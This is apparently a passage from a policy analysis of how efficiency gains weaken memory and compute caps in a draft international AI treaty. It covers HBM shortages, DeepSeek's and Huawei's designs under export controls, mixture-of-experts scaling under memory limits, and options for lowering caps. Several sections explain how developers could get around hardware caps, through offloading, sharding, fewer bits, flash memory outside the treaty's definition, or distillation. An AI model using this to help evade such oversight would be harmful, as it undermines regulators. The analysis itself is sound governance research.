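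The difference is small over one year but can become very large over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 at 10^18 FLOP, compared with a 3,360-fold gain for developers who moved up to 10^22 FLOP.

A small cluster that had to rely on its own models would therefore probably see compute needs fall by about 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. The sixteen H100s in the draft treaty could do training runs thousands of times larger than these experiments, so compute needs might fall somewhat faster on them. A small cluster could progress much faster if larger models were available elsewhere, because its operator could train on their output.

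A cap that applied to everyone would slow this kind of catch-up. Developers could still distil existing models, but no one would be training larger ones for new models to learn from. New methods would also be harder to find, because a change can look unimportant in small experiments and still be very valuable in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Better data might still bring gains, and researchers could find improvements that work equally well at any size.

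### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most outside estimates rely on guesses about how much compute the leading companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

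The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. It is therefore more complete than the estimates above, which usually leave such training out. However, a reply to the post points out that "most" allows the strongest models to have used more.

Kaplan's statement fits the higher estimates better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year. If Anthropic's grew as fast, better methods would have had to cut compute needs more than 5-fold a year to contribute more than the extra compute did. But Anthropic's training compute may have grown more slowly, and Kaplan may be counting better data as algorithmic progress.

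Anthropic has also called for a lower regulatory threshold. It supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress if compute needs fall 6-fold a year, or nearly five years if they fall 1.6-fold a year.

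### The estimates compared

The compute needed to match an ability that someone else has already reached seems most likely to fall 6-fold to 20-fold a year for a developer who can use existing models and data. Anson Ho's best guess for overall progress, 10-fold a year, is within that range. For a small developer working alone, a fall of about 2-fold a year is more plausible.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Uncertainty |
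|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | better learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer itself | about 1.3 | a rough personal estimate |
| Gundlach | same loss with data and model size fixed, 2019–2026 | 1.6 (2.2 with better data) | one small model; some tricks may not work at larger sizes |
| Patel and Han | better recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | small models; assumes the gains multiply |
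| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining as training runs grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | extrapolated over five factors of ten |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | pretraining compute for the same performance, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | models with the best methods at each date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | all training, including after pretraining | 10 | 2 to 50 |
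| MIRI, Scher's analysis | catching up with older models, including by distillation, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Scher's overall view is 20, with a range of 2 to 200 |

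## Market behaviour and the record of developers short of memory

In 2026 developers tried to buy far more memory than factories could make, even though they need fewer gigabytes each year for the same work.

### TurboQuant and the price of memory shares

Shares in memory makers fell in March 2026 when Google publicized TurboQuant, its method for compressing the key-value (KV) cache. Investors feared that AI companies would soon need fewer chips. TurboQuant was a weak reason for that fear because the paper was already a year old, the method doesn't reduce the memory needed for weights or training, and operators could already halve their caches by storing them in 8 bits.

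On its April earnings call, SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), responded to the worry that memory-saving methods would reduce demand. Song Chang-seok, its head of flash marketing, said these methods let operators offer more AI services with the same memory, and that longer texts and more simultaneous users would eventually require more of it (The Investor, *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*). Fan (2026) argued similarly in September, in *AI efficiency fuels Jevons Paradox debate over HBM demand*, that wider use could still raise demand for memory even if each AI task gets cheaper.

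SK Hynix's sales have so far supported this argument, though a company that sells memory would be expected to make it. Its revenue rose from 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 to 104.6 trillion in the third, when its operating margin was 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

SK Hynix and Samsung shares did fall later, for a different reason, and by 20 November each company had lost about a third of its value in three months. Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, quotes the analyst Jim Handy, who expects memory prices to return eventually to their 2024 level. Handy worries that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which spend roughly 40% of their revenue on equipment, may have to stop. Memory makers base today's output on forecasts from two years ago, so a sudden change in demand in either direction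 moves prices sharply.

A week later, investors rewarded a technique that saves memory on AI chips. Shares in the flash maker Kioxia rose 21% in two days after Nvidia showed flash drives doing a job normally reserved for that memory, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Kioxia Stock Has Soared 21% in Two Days*. Moving data out of HBM increases demand for the memory that receives it. These price swings don't measure how much work a gigabyte can do, so they are little help in judging a memory cap.

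### The memory shortage

HBM is made from the same kind of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. Each wafer used for HBM therefore leaves one fewer for phones, as the market research firm IDC (2025) explained. By August 2026, DRAM and flash cost more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to IDC (2026).

IDC's December figures, reported by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, show that the phone market is losing out. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, and the average phone to cost $682 in 2027. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. It expects no relief before the second half of 2028, partly because new factories will serve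 AI and servers first.

SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, while memory prices in general had risen more than fourfold. Most of its sales growth therefore probably came from higher prices, and the number of gigabytes it shipped may have grown quite slowly.

Supply contracts are better evidence of what buyers expect than share prices or remarks on earnings calls. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that 14 large customers have signed supply agreements with SK Hynix, usually for five years and backed by deposits. Including orders still under negotiation, the company has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Buyers who expected better algorithms to cut their total memory needs within a year or two would have little reason to make such commitments.

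Some customers also plan to move from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, which would let them build more AI chips from a limited supply. The same number of memory dies makes one and a half times as many eight-layer stacks, and because the newer dies hold more, each stack loses less than a third of its capacity. If a cluster's total memory is capped, using chips with less memory each allows more processors under the same cap.

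### Where the savings go

Economists call this pattern the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is strong enough to raise total consumption. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. For memory:

> total memory needed = amount of work × memory per unit of work

If a new method cuts the memory per conversation to a quarter and operators then serve five times as many conversations, they need 25% more memory than before.

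Longer texts can quickly use up a memory saving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 GB200 chips with 13,400 GB of HBM, running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model with latent attention, 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. The weights take up 500 GB. A request of 8,000 tokens needs about 0.28 GB of cache, so the rack has room for about 46,000 such requests. At 128,000 tokens, a length a programming agent can easily reach, it has room for about 2,900. These figures cover only memory, not whether the processors could keep up with that many users. Going from short questions to long agent sessions thus uses up a sixteenfold saving in cache memory.

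Nvidia describes using memory savings in the same way. Elmeleegy writes that storing weights and caches in 4 bits leaves room in HBM for more context and more simultaneous users, and that some agents now process up to 3 million tokens in a task. But once enough users share a chip to use all its bandwidth, more capacity only raises the cost.

Developers also use the memory they save to build larger models. Moonshot switched Kimi K2 to 4-bit weights, which cut its size by about 40%. A year after K2, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which also uses 4-bit weights but takes up more memory than K2 did before the switch.

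SK Hynix claims, according to Digital Today, that memory-saving methods increase demand for memory because they make AI services cheaper to provide and so expand them. That is plausible, but sales figures alone can't show how much of the demand in 2026 the savings caused. People also use AI more because the models have improved, and demand for memory might have grown even without better compression.

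### Why strong demand does not show that a cap is holding

Epoch AI compared growth in the supply of tokens with growth in demand for them. The combined arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grows about 3.4-fold a year and their combined memory bandwidth about 4.1-fold. The number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Epoch concludes that a shortage of computing capacity is near or has already begun, and notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at busy hours.

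These are figures for tokens actually processed, so they also allow a rough estimate of how much more operators get from their hardware:

> per unit of bandwidth: 10 ÷ 4.1 = about 2.4-fold a year
>
> per unit of arithmetic speed: 10 ÷ 3.4 = about 2.9-fold a year

Neither is a clean measure of how fast a memory cap weakens, because operators may have moved users to smaller models, put idle chips to work or shifted chips from training to inference. Epoch doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and it counts input tokens the same as output tokens, though input tokens take fewer resources to process. Still, operators were doing more with each GB/s of memory bandwidth while they could not get enough memory.

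That is why a shortage can't show that a memory cap works. On the draft treaty's 1,280 GB cluster, switching from a 16-bit cache to a 4-bit one lets the 70-billion-parameter model serve more than three times as many long conversations. The operator may be turning users away both before and after the switch, and would pay for more memory in either case, even though the cap permits far more work afterwards. If anything, the operator should be willing to pay more per gigabyte after the switch, because each gigabyte brings in more revenue.

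If AI companies cut their spending and memory prices collapse, as Handy predicts, that won't mean a cap has stopped restricting anyone either.

The shortage does show that memory is valuable to those who run models for many people. A government that withholds it denies a rival something the rival can't easily replace. Because anyone can use published algorithms, a developer under a cap may remain just as far behind uncapped competitors as before, even while its own models improve. A cap can therefore still preserve a lead after it has failed to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

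### What DeepSeek and Huawei designed around

The usual account is that export controls forced Chinese developers to innovate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a version of it, arguing that Chinese laboratories are working around hardware limits and that DeepSeek's advances came from better memory management and synthetic data rather than from the most advanced chips.

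Export controls constrained DeepSeek, but the chips it had were not short of memory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the October 2022 rules. The H800 has the H100's full 80 GB of HBM, but Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 GB/s.

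DeepSeek responded to those slower links most directly by limiting communication. V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers, for instance. The slower links also gave DeepSeek an indirect reason to save memory. Splitting each layer's arithmetic among several chips needs fast links, and DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3 that careful use of memory had allowed it to train the model without such splitting. So the controls probably encouraged some of the memory-saving methods in V3's training, such as recomputing results that take little compute and storing activations in 8 bits.

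The case is weaker for latent attention, DeepSeek's most influential memory saving. It appeared in May 2024, seven months before the United States restricted HBM. Liang said in the same 36Kr interview that it came from the personal interest of a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs had changed, and that a team then needed months to make it work. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek gave a reason for the design that applies to every developer, which was that models' demand for memory was growing by more than 1,000% a year and the HBM on a chip by less than 50%.

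Huawei's position is different because it makes AI chips and needs HBM for them. In September 2025 it announced that it would use HBM of its own design, and planned two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 950. The version for reading prompts was to have 128 GB of cheaper memory at 1,600 GB/s, and the version for generating text and training was to have 144 GB at 4,000 GB/s. Reading a prompt needs little bandwidth, so this plan reserves the faster memory for the work that depends on it. Huawei's Unified Cache Manager, from the same year, also saves HBM.

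This may well have been engineering under pressure, but Nvidia faced no export control on its supply and made a similar choice. In the same month, it announced the Rubin CPX, a prompt-reading chip that also has 128 GB of memory cheaper than HBM.

### The same ideas without export controls

Similar work is common where the controls didn't apply, and much of it came first, which suggests that the controls didn't cause these inventions.

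| Way of saving memory | Developers free of the controls | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller attention cache | Google: multi-query attention (2019), grouped-query attention (2023) | DeepSeek: latent attention (2024), merged tokens (2026) |
| 4-bit weights | GPTQ (2022); OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025); DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
| Smaller training state | Microsoft's ZeRO (2019); 8-bit Adam (2022) | 16-bit averages in DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
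| Cheaper memory for part of the data | FlexGen (2023); Nvidia's Dynamo (2025) | Huawei's Unified Cache Manager (2025); DeepSeek's Engram (2026) |

Much of the work in the middle column came from people who were short of memory for other reasons. FlexGen's developers, many of them at universities, wanted to run large models on cheap chips. Google and Nvidia had plenty of hardware, but they also had a great many users, and saving memory lowers the cost of serving them.

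The controls on China also did not push all Chinese developers the same way. Alibaba kept grouped-query attention in Qwen-2.5 after DeepSeek published latent attention. Mistral in France and Sarvam in India, which the controls did not target, adopted DeepSeek's design.

Controls may still speed up work on efficient algorithms, even if they are not the source of it. DeepSeek has cut its cache per token further than any other developer with a comparable published record, and a company with unlimited chips might have stopped sooner. But the leading American companies publish little about their models' designs. They may have made similar savings, in which case DeepSeek only looks exceptional because it publishes.

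The shortage has since made this harder to test. Customers are asking SK Hynix for twice what it can supply, so American companies now have a strong reason to economize on memory as well. Lifting the controls would not remove that reason, and a regulator should expect memory-saving research to continue with or without them.

### Whether HBM still holds China back

AI Frontiers takes nearly the opposite view to Chatham House. It argues that the memory controls work despite their gaps, and that a shortage of HBM will limit how many advanced chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. AI Frontiers estimates that China will produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, but calls the figure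 highly uncertain.

The uncertainty may be larger than it appears. The estimate starts from 7 million "dies", but the arithmetic works only if each one is a complete stack. If each were a single layer and a stack needed eight, the total would be below 80,000 chips. The stockpile figure also assumes that every finished chip works. At the 70% success rate that AI Frontiers applies to domestic production, the figure would fall to about 1.1 million.

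Chatham House is mainly concerned with how good a model Chinese developers can build, and AI Frontiers with how many chips they can make, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek needed only 2,048 chips to train V3. Serving a popular model to hundreds of millions of people takes far more, and a shortage of HBM is hard to avoid at that scale. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

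Better algorithms could also ease the shortage of chips. If Huawei's customers needed half as much memory per chip, Huawei could fit each chip with four memory stacks instead of eight and make twice as many chips from the same supply of stacks. Each chip would also have half the bandwidth, so this would work only if the algorithms cut the bytes read per token as much as the bytes stored. DeepSeek's newest attention designs reduce both, but they don't shrink the model's weights.

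American policy may ease the memory shortage sooner. The H200s that China can apply to buy under the January 2026 rule come with HBM already attached. By IAPS's estimate, the initial quota could be 50% larger than the number of chips AI Frontiers expects China to equip with its own HBM in 2026.

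## A worked comparison of memory caps and compute caps

If cap decay stays the same every year, one formula covers both kinds of cap, with the decay as the yearly gain:

> effective allowance = cap × (yearly gain)^years

The effective allowance is the amount of memory or compute that the same work would have needed with the methods of the year the cap began. The table applies the formula to four rates from the two sections on released models.

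| Yearly gain | What the rate describes | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | weights stored in fewer bits, 2022–2026 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | training compute, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 9 | 243 |
| 6 | training compute, Ho and colleagues | 36 | 7,776 |
| 11 | parameters needed for the same benchmark scores | 121 | 161,051 |

If memory efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the draft treaty's 1,280 GB would be as useful after five years as about 6,900 GB is now. If compute efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match, after five years, one that now takes 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 78 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, so even this row extrapolates a long way from a short trend.

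The last row can't be a realistic forecast, because it implies that work which now fills 1,280 GB will fit in 8 MB, or 4 million parameters at 16 bits each. Spread over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 31 numbers per token, leaving none for the model's layers. 8 MB is also less than half a percent of the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Small errors in the rate also compound quickly. The published doubling times for capability density imply growth of between 10.8-fold and 14.3-fold a year, which becomes 147,000-fold to 598,000-fold over five years.

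### A gain that runs out

A more realistic model splits the memory a task needs into a part that better methods can shrink and a floor that they can't. As a share of the original amount:

> memory still needed = floor + (1 − floor) ÷ (yearly gain)^years

The capacity experiments suggest a value for the floor. A memory of 1,280 GB holds 640 billion 16-bit weights. If each weight stores 2 bits of facts, the facts alone take 160 GB, an eighth of the total. A developer who wants to keep all of them could never reduce the memory needed by more than a factor of 8.

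| Yearly gain | After two years | After five years | After five years with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 243 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7,776 |
| 11 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 161,051 |

With a floor, the total memory saving after five years depends mostly on how much the developer is willing to let the model forget, and hardly on the yearly rate unless that rate is very low. A developer who gives up 99% of the facts has a floor of 1.6 GB, and an 11-fold yearly gain then adds up to a saving of about 500-fold after three years and 800-fold after five.

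Compute needs presumably have a floor too, but measurements so far haven't established its value. Suppose compute needs keep falling 3-fold a year while memory needs fall 11-fold a year towards the one-eighth floor. The memory cap weakens more at first, but the compute cap has weakened as much after a little under two years. After five years, the memory cap has weakened 8-fold and the compute cap 243-fold. So which cap weakens faster can depend on the length of the period.

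### Savings that overlap and savings that conflict

Many methods reduce both memory and training compute, so the two gains, treated separately so far, overlap. If a developer gets the same ability from half the parameters with the same training text, memory and training compute both halve. Multiplying an 11-fold memory gain by a 6-fold compute gain to get a 66-fold improvement would count much of the improvement twice.

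The smaller model often has to be trained on more text to match the larger model's performance. If it has half the parameters and is trained on three times as many tokens, it still uses half the memory, but training takes 1.5 times as many operations.

| Change | Memory | Operations or time |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, same text | less | fewer operations |
| Smaller model, much more text | less | more operations to train, fewer to run |
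| Weights in fewer bits | less | about the same number of operations |
| Recomputing activations | less | up to a third more operations |
| Offloading | less HBM, same total | same operations, often more time |
| Mixture-of-experts | usually more | fewer operations |

### Mixture-of-experts models under a memory cap

To find out when mixture-of-experts models are worth the extra memory, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion parameters and fitted one formula to all of them:

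> loss = a × E^δ × N^(α + γ ln E) + b × E^ω × D^(β + ζ ln E) + c

N is the number of parameters active for each token, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the number of experts (slightly adjusted when it is very small or very large). The constant c is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed number of experts, the formula is a familiar scaling law with one term for model size and one for training data. Because ln E appears in the exponents, the number of experts can change how much adding parameters or training tokens helps.

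With a fixed compute budget, adding experts always lowered the loss, provided the developer also used fewer active parameters and more text. The table shows the best settings for 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. The last three columns are estimates based on Ludziejewski and colleagues' layer sizes, assuming experts in every layer and excluding activations.

| Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters | Training memory at 16 bytes each | At 7 bytes each |
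|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 19 billion | 300 GB | 130 GB |
| 4 | 15.8 billion | 105 billion | 49 billion | 780 GB | 340 GB |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 116 billion | 84 billion | 1,350 GB | 590 GB |
| 16 | 13.2 billion | 127 billion | 150 billion | 2,400 GB | 1,050 GB |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 137 billion | 270 billion | 4,400 GB | 1,900 GB |

The 1,280 GB limit would not hinder an ordinary model of this kind, but it would rule out versions with eight or more experts, so the developer would lose part of the compute saving. If the developer then cuts the training state from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, as FlashOptim does, sixteen experts fit, and a method that reduces only memory use in effect saves compute too.

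Ludziejewski and colleagues also worked out the best number of experts when the finished model has to run in a given amount of memory, with 16-bit weights and room to cache 16,000 tokens:

| Training budget | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

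Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stop being worthwhile when memory is scarce relative to compute. If the pattern in those results continues, the best dense model to train with 10^24 FLOP has about 200 billion parameters, which take up 400 GB at two bytes each. A developer with only 80 GB can hold at most 40 billion parameters, so it does better to use all of them for every token.

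Mixture-of-experts models can still outperform ordinary models when memory is the limit. In one test, models with one, two and four experts had the same total size, 1.1 billion parameters, and the same training compute. The models with two and four experts did better than the model with one. They have fewer active parameters, so they could train on more text with the same compute. They also needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token to run, respectively, and had smaller key-value caches. As a rule of thumb, a model with E experts, where E is at most eight, outperforms an ordinary model of the same total size trained with the best balance of size and text, if the model with experts trains on E times as much text.

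The largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and each used only one large expert per token. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect the finer-grained experts in newer designs to perform even better. Their formula fits less well for models trained on very little or very much text, and a tight memory cap would push developers toward such training.

### When two caps last longer than one

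Suppose a government wants to keep some ability out of reach, and the ability needs more than the cap allows. Turning the first formula around gives the time until it fits:

> years a cap holds = log(amount needed ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If an ability needs 8 times the allowed memory and memory needs halve each year, the memory cap blocks it for three years. A compute cap also blocks it for three years if it needs 27 times the allowed compute and compute needs fall to a third each year. If the same model can make both savings, both caps fail at the same time, and using them together delays the ability no longer than using either one alone.

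If the two rates differ, the pair lasts as long as the more durable cap. With an annual memory gain of 1.4-fold and an annual compute gain of 6-fold, the memory cap in this example holds for 6.2 years and the compute cap for 1.8. A government that doesn't know the rates in advance might want both caps for that reason alone.

The pair outlasts both of its parts only when the savings conflict, so that whatever gets a developer under one cap raises the need for the other resource. The extra time is:

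> extra years = log(added cost) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Suppose both caps would fail after three years. Conflicts between them would delay that by only months. If the developer can meet the memory cap only by recomputing activations, the run needs a third more operations than the compute cap allows. If better methods reduce the operations needed 3-fold a year, they make up for that in about three months. If the developer instead has to do without mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 2-fold saving, the delay is under eight months, or under five if methods improve 6-fold a year. The delay is shorter still if memory savings arrive first and make room for the experts.

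The result is similar with the draft treaty's own numbers. At 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary model with 200 billion parameters would need 3,200 GB to train at 16 bytes per parameter. Within 1,280 GB, a developer could train a model with only 80 billion parameters and would have to use the same FLOP on 2.1 trillion tokens instead of about 0.8 trillion. The memory limit therefore forces a worse balance of model size and training text. At 5 bytes per parameter, the larger model needs only 1,000 GB, so the memory limit hardly affects it.

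A better case for using both caps is that they restrict different activities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists activities that a limit on training compute misses, including long reasoning at the time of use, training on another model's output, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A memory cap does affect running and fine-tuning, because the weights have to fit in memory and long reasoning fills the cache. But many of the leading open models already fit in 1,280 GB.

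### Cluster capacity, chip capacity and chip bandwidth

A buyer can make up for some limits with more chips and for others with more time. The table compares three kinds of memory cap with the two usual kinds of compute cap.

| What the rule limits | Do more chips help? | Does more time help? | Methods that weaken it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory of a cluster | no | no | smaller models, fewer bits |
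| Memory of each chip | yes | only with offloading | sharding |
| Bandwidth of each chip | yes | yes | smaller caches, fewer bits, larger batches |
| Arithmetic speed of a cluster | no | yes | better training methods |
| Total training FLOP | no | no | better training methods |

Slow hardware can finish a large job if it runs for long enough. For example, a model on a chip with half the bandwidth can write the same report in twice the time. But running for longer doesn't reduce the space needed to store the model's weights, so a cap on total memory capacity is harder to get around than a cap on speed.

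That holds only if the cap counts every place where the weights could be stored. The draft treaty refers to "accelerator memory", which leaves out ordinary server memory. High-bandwidth flash would make the definition more important. *HyPAIC* (2026) assumes stacks that each hold 576 GB, 16 times the capacity of a current HBM stack, and deliver 1,000 GB/s. Three of these stacks would exceed 1,280 GB if flash counts, but would add nothing to the total if only HBM counts.

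Capacity and bandwidth also limit each other, because a chip whose memory is full of weights has to read all of it for each token. *RPU* (2026) gives the example of a 48 GB HBM3E stack, which can deliver its whole contents about 27 times a second. The flash stack in the *HyPAIC* design can do so fewer than two times a second. A chip designer who wants more bandwidth from HBM normally has to add stacks, which adds capacity even if it isn't needed. A cap on capacity therefore also roughly caps bandwidth. For example, 1,280 GB of these HBM3E stacks can deliver about 34,000 GB/s. *RPU* proposes memory with less capacity for the same bandwidth, which would allow more bandwidth under the same capacity cap.

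A fixed limit on each chip becomes stricter relative to the best chips as those chips improve. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's memory bandwidth grew about 4-fold from the A100 to the B200, and its 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about 7-fold. The chips came out roughly four years apart, so a buyer held to a fixed bandwidth fell behind by about 1.4-fold a year per chip, and a buyer held to a fixed arithmetic speed by about 1.6-fold. This widening gap helps a government stay ahead of a rival, but it does not keep any particular ability out of the rival's reach.

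### Lowering the cap over time

The obvious response to a weakening cap is to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to do this quickly, and cites the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update FLOP thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. The draft treaty goes further by letting the head of its technical body change the training thresholds or the size limit for unmonitored clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

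A timetable for lowering the limits would have to follow a rate of improvement that nobody knows well. To offset a 3-fold yearly gain, regulators would have to cut the limit of sixteen H100s to a single H100 within two and a half years. To offset a 6-fold gain, they would have to do so within a year and a half. The memory limit would fall to 32 GB, the memory of one gaming card, in eleven years if the yearly gain were 1.4-fold and in three and a half years if it were 3-fold.

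Limits at those sizes are hard to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the threshold falls, inspectors could still supervise declared chips and track new ones from the factory, at greater cost. They expect finding undeclared hardware to become unworkable first, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen H100s partly for this reason, though they allow that the limit might have to fall to eight.

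Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. A timetable based on past efficiency would still miss dangers from other sources, such as longer reasoning.

### Starting low

Regulators can also set the first limit well below the level that seems dangerous, which leaves a margin for methods to improve. Scher and colleagues put their ban at 10^24 FLOP, while training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Methods that improve 3-fold a year would use up that margin in one year, and methods that improve 6-fold a year would use it up in seven months. The hundredfold gap between the monitoring threshold and the ban would last 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate.

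The draft would restrict harmless work. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone training another like them would need a special exemption. The draft sets the limit this low anyway because nobody can say in advance at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what the navies already had.

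Starting with a low cap works less well for memory than for compute, because developers can't take back models they have already released. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, so a cap meant to stop people from running it would have to be below the memory of eight H100s, and would also cover many ordinary servers.

### Monitoring more hardware

If small clusters become capable enough to be a concern, governments can monitor them instead of banning more kinds of training. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one way to address training spread over many sites. The draft treaty would let inspectors restrict memory bandwidth, arithmetic speed and the links between chips in monitored facilities. Training a model needs much faster links than running one, so slow links could make a data centre nearly useless for building new models while still letting it run existing services.

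This approach lets people keep using AI, which makes it easier to accept politically, but it requires more inspectors in more places every year. Scher and colleagues say that if the trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Restricting research

Research restrictions try to slow algorithmic progress, while the other responses all try to keep up with it. Slowing the yearly gain has a larger effect than any other change in the formula. Cutting it from 3-fold to 1.4-fold reduces the total gain over five years from 243-fold to 5.4-fold.

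The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. It would also restrict research on training models across separate sites and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress, which no one setting a timetable could have anticipated.

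They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that a state which won't open its military data centres to inspectors is unlikely to open a secret research programme. Both he and Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people work at the frontier. The draft estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, as Barnett warns, rules aimed at human researchers will be much less effective.

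Memory-saving research would be especially hard to restrict. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, so it seems to exclude cache compression and offloading. These techniques are also useful to anyone who wants to run a model cheaply on a phone or an old server, and far more people work on them than a few leading companies employ. A ban also wouldn't remove methods that are already public. Developers who still use 16 bytes per parameter could switch to 7 without new research, so a memory cap would keep weakening for some time after the ban took effect.

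### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Better methods help developers with plenty of hardware as well as those with little. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lowers the cost of an existing ability, so more people can afford it. The performance effect lets every developer, including those who spend the most, get more for the same money.

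Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower and both become 3-fold more efficient each year. After 4.2 years, the follower can do what the leader could do at the start. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first, and that they can use the years before it spreads to prepare. For example, a company whose model finds software flaws could repair them before weaker models can exploit them. The leaders may even pull further ahead, because they also raise their spending and keep some methods secret.

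This is why an export control can preserve a lead even as the control weakens. But under a treaty that caps everybody, no developer is allowed to build the more capable model that the defence would rely on. Scher and colleagues would not rely on such a model anyway, because they expect some technologies to favour the attacker.

Pilz and colleagues make two exceptions. First, performance on some tasks has a ceiling, so followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better program hardly helps. Second, a lead may give no protection when attack is easier than defence. They write that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.
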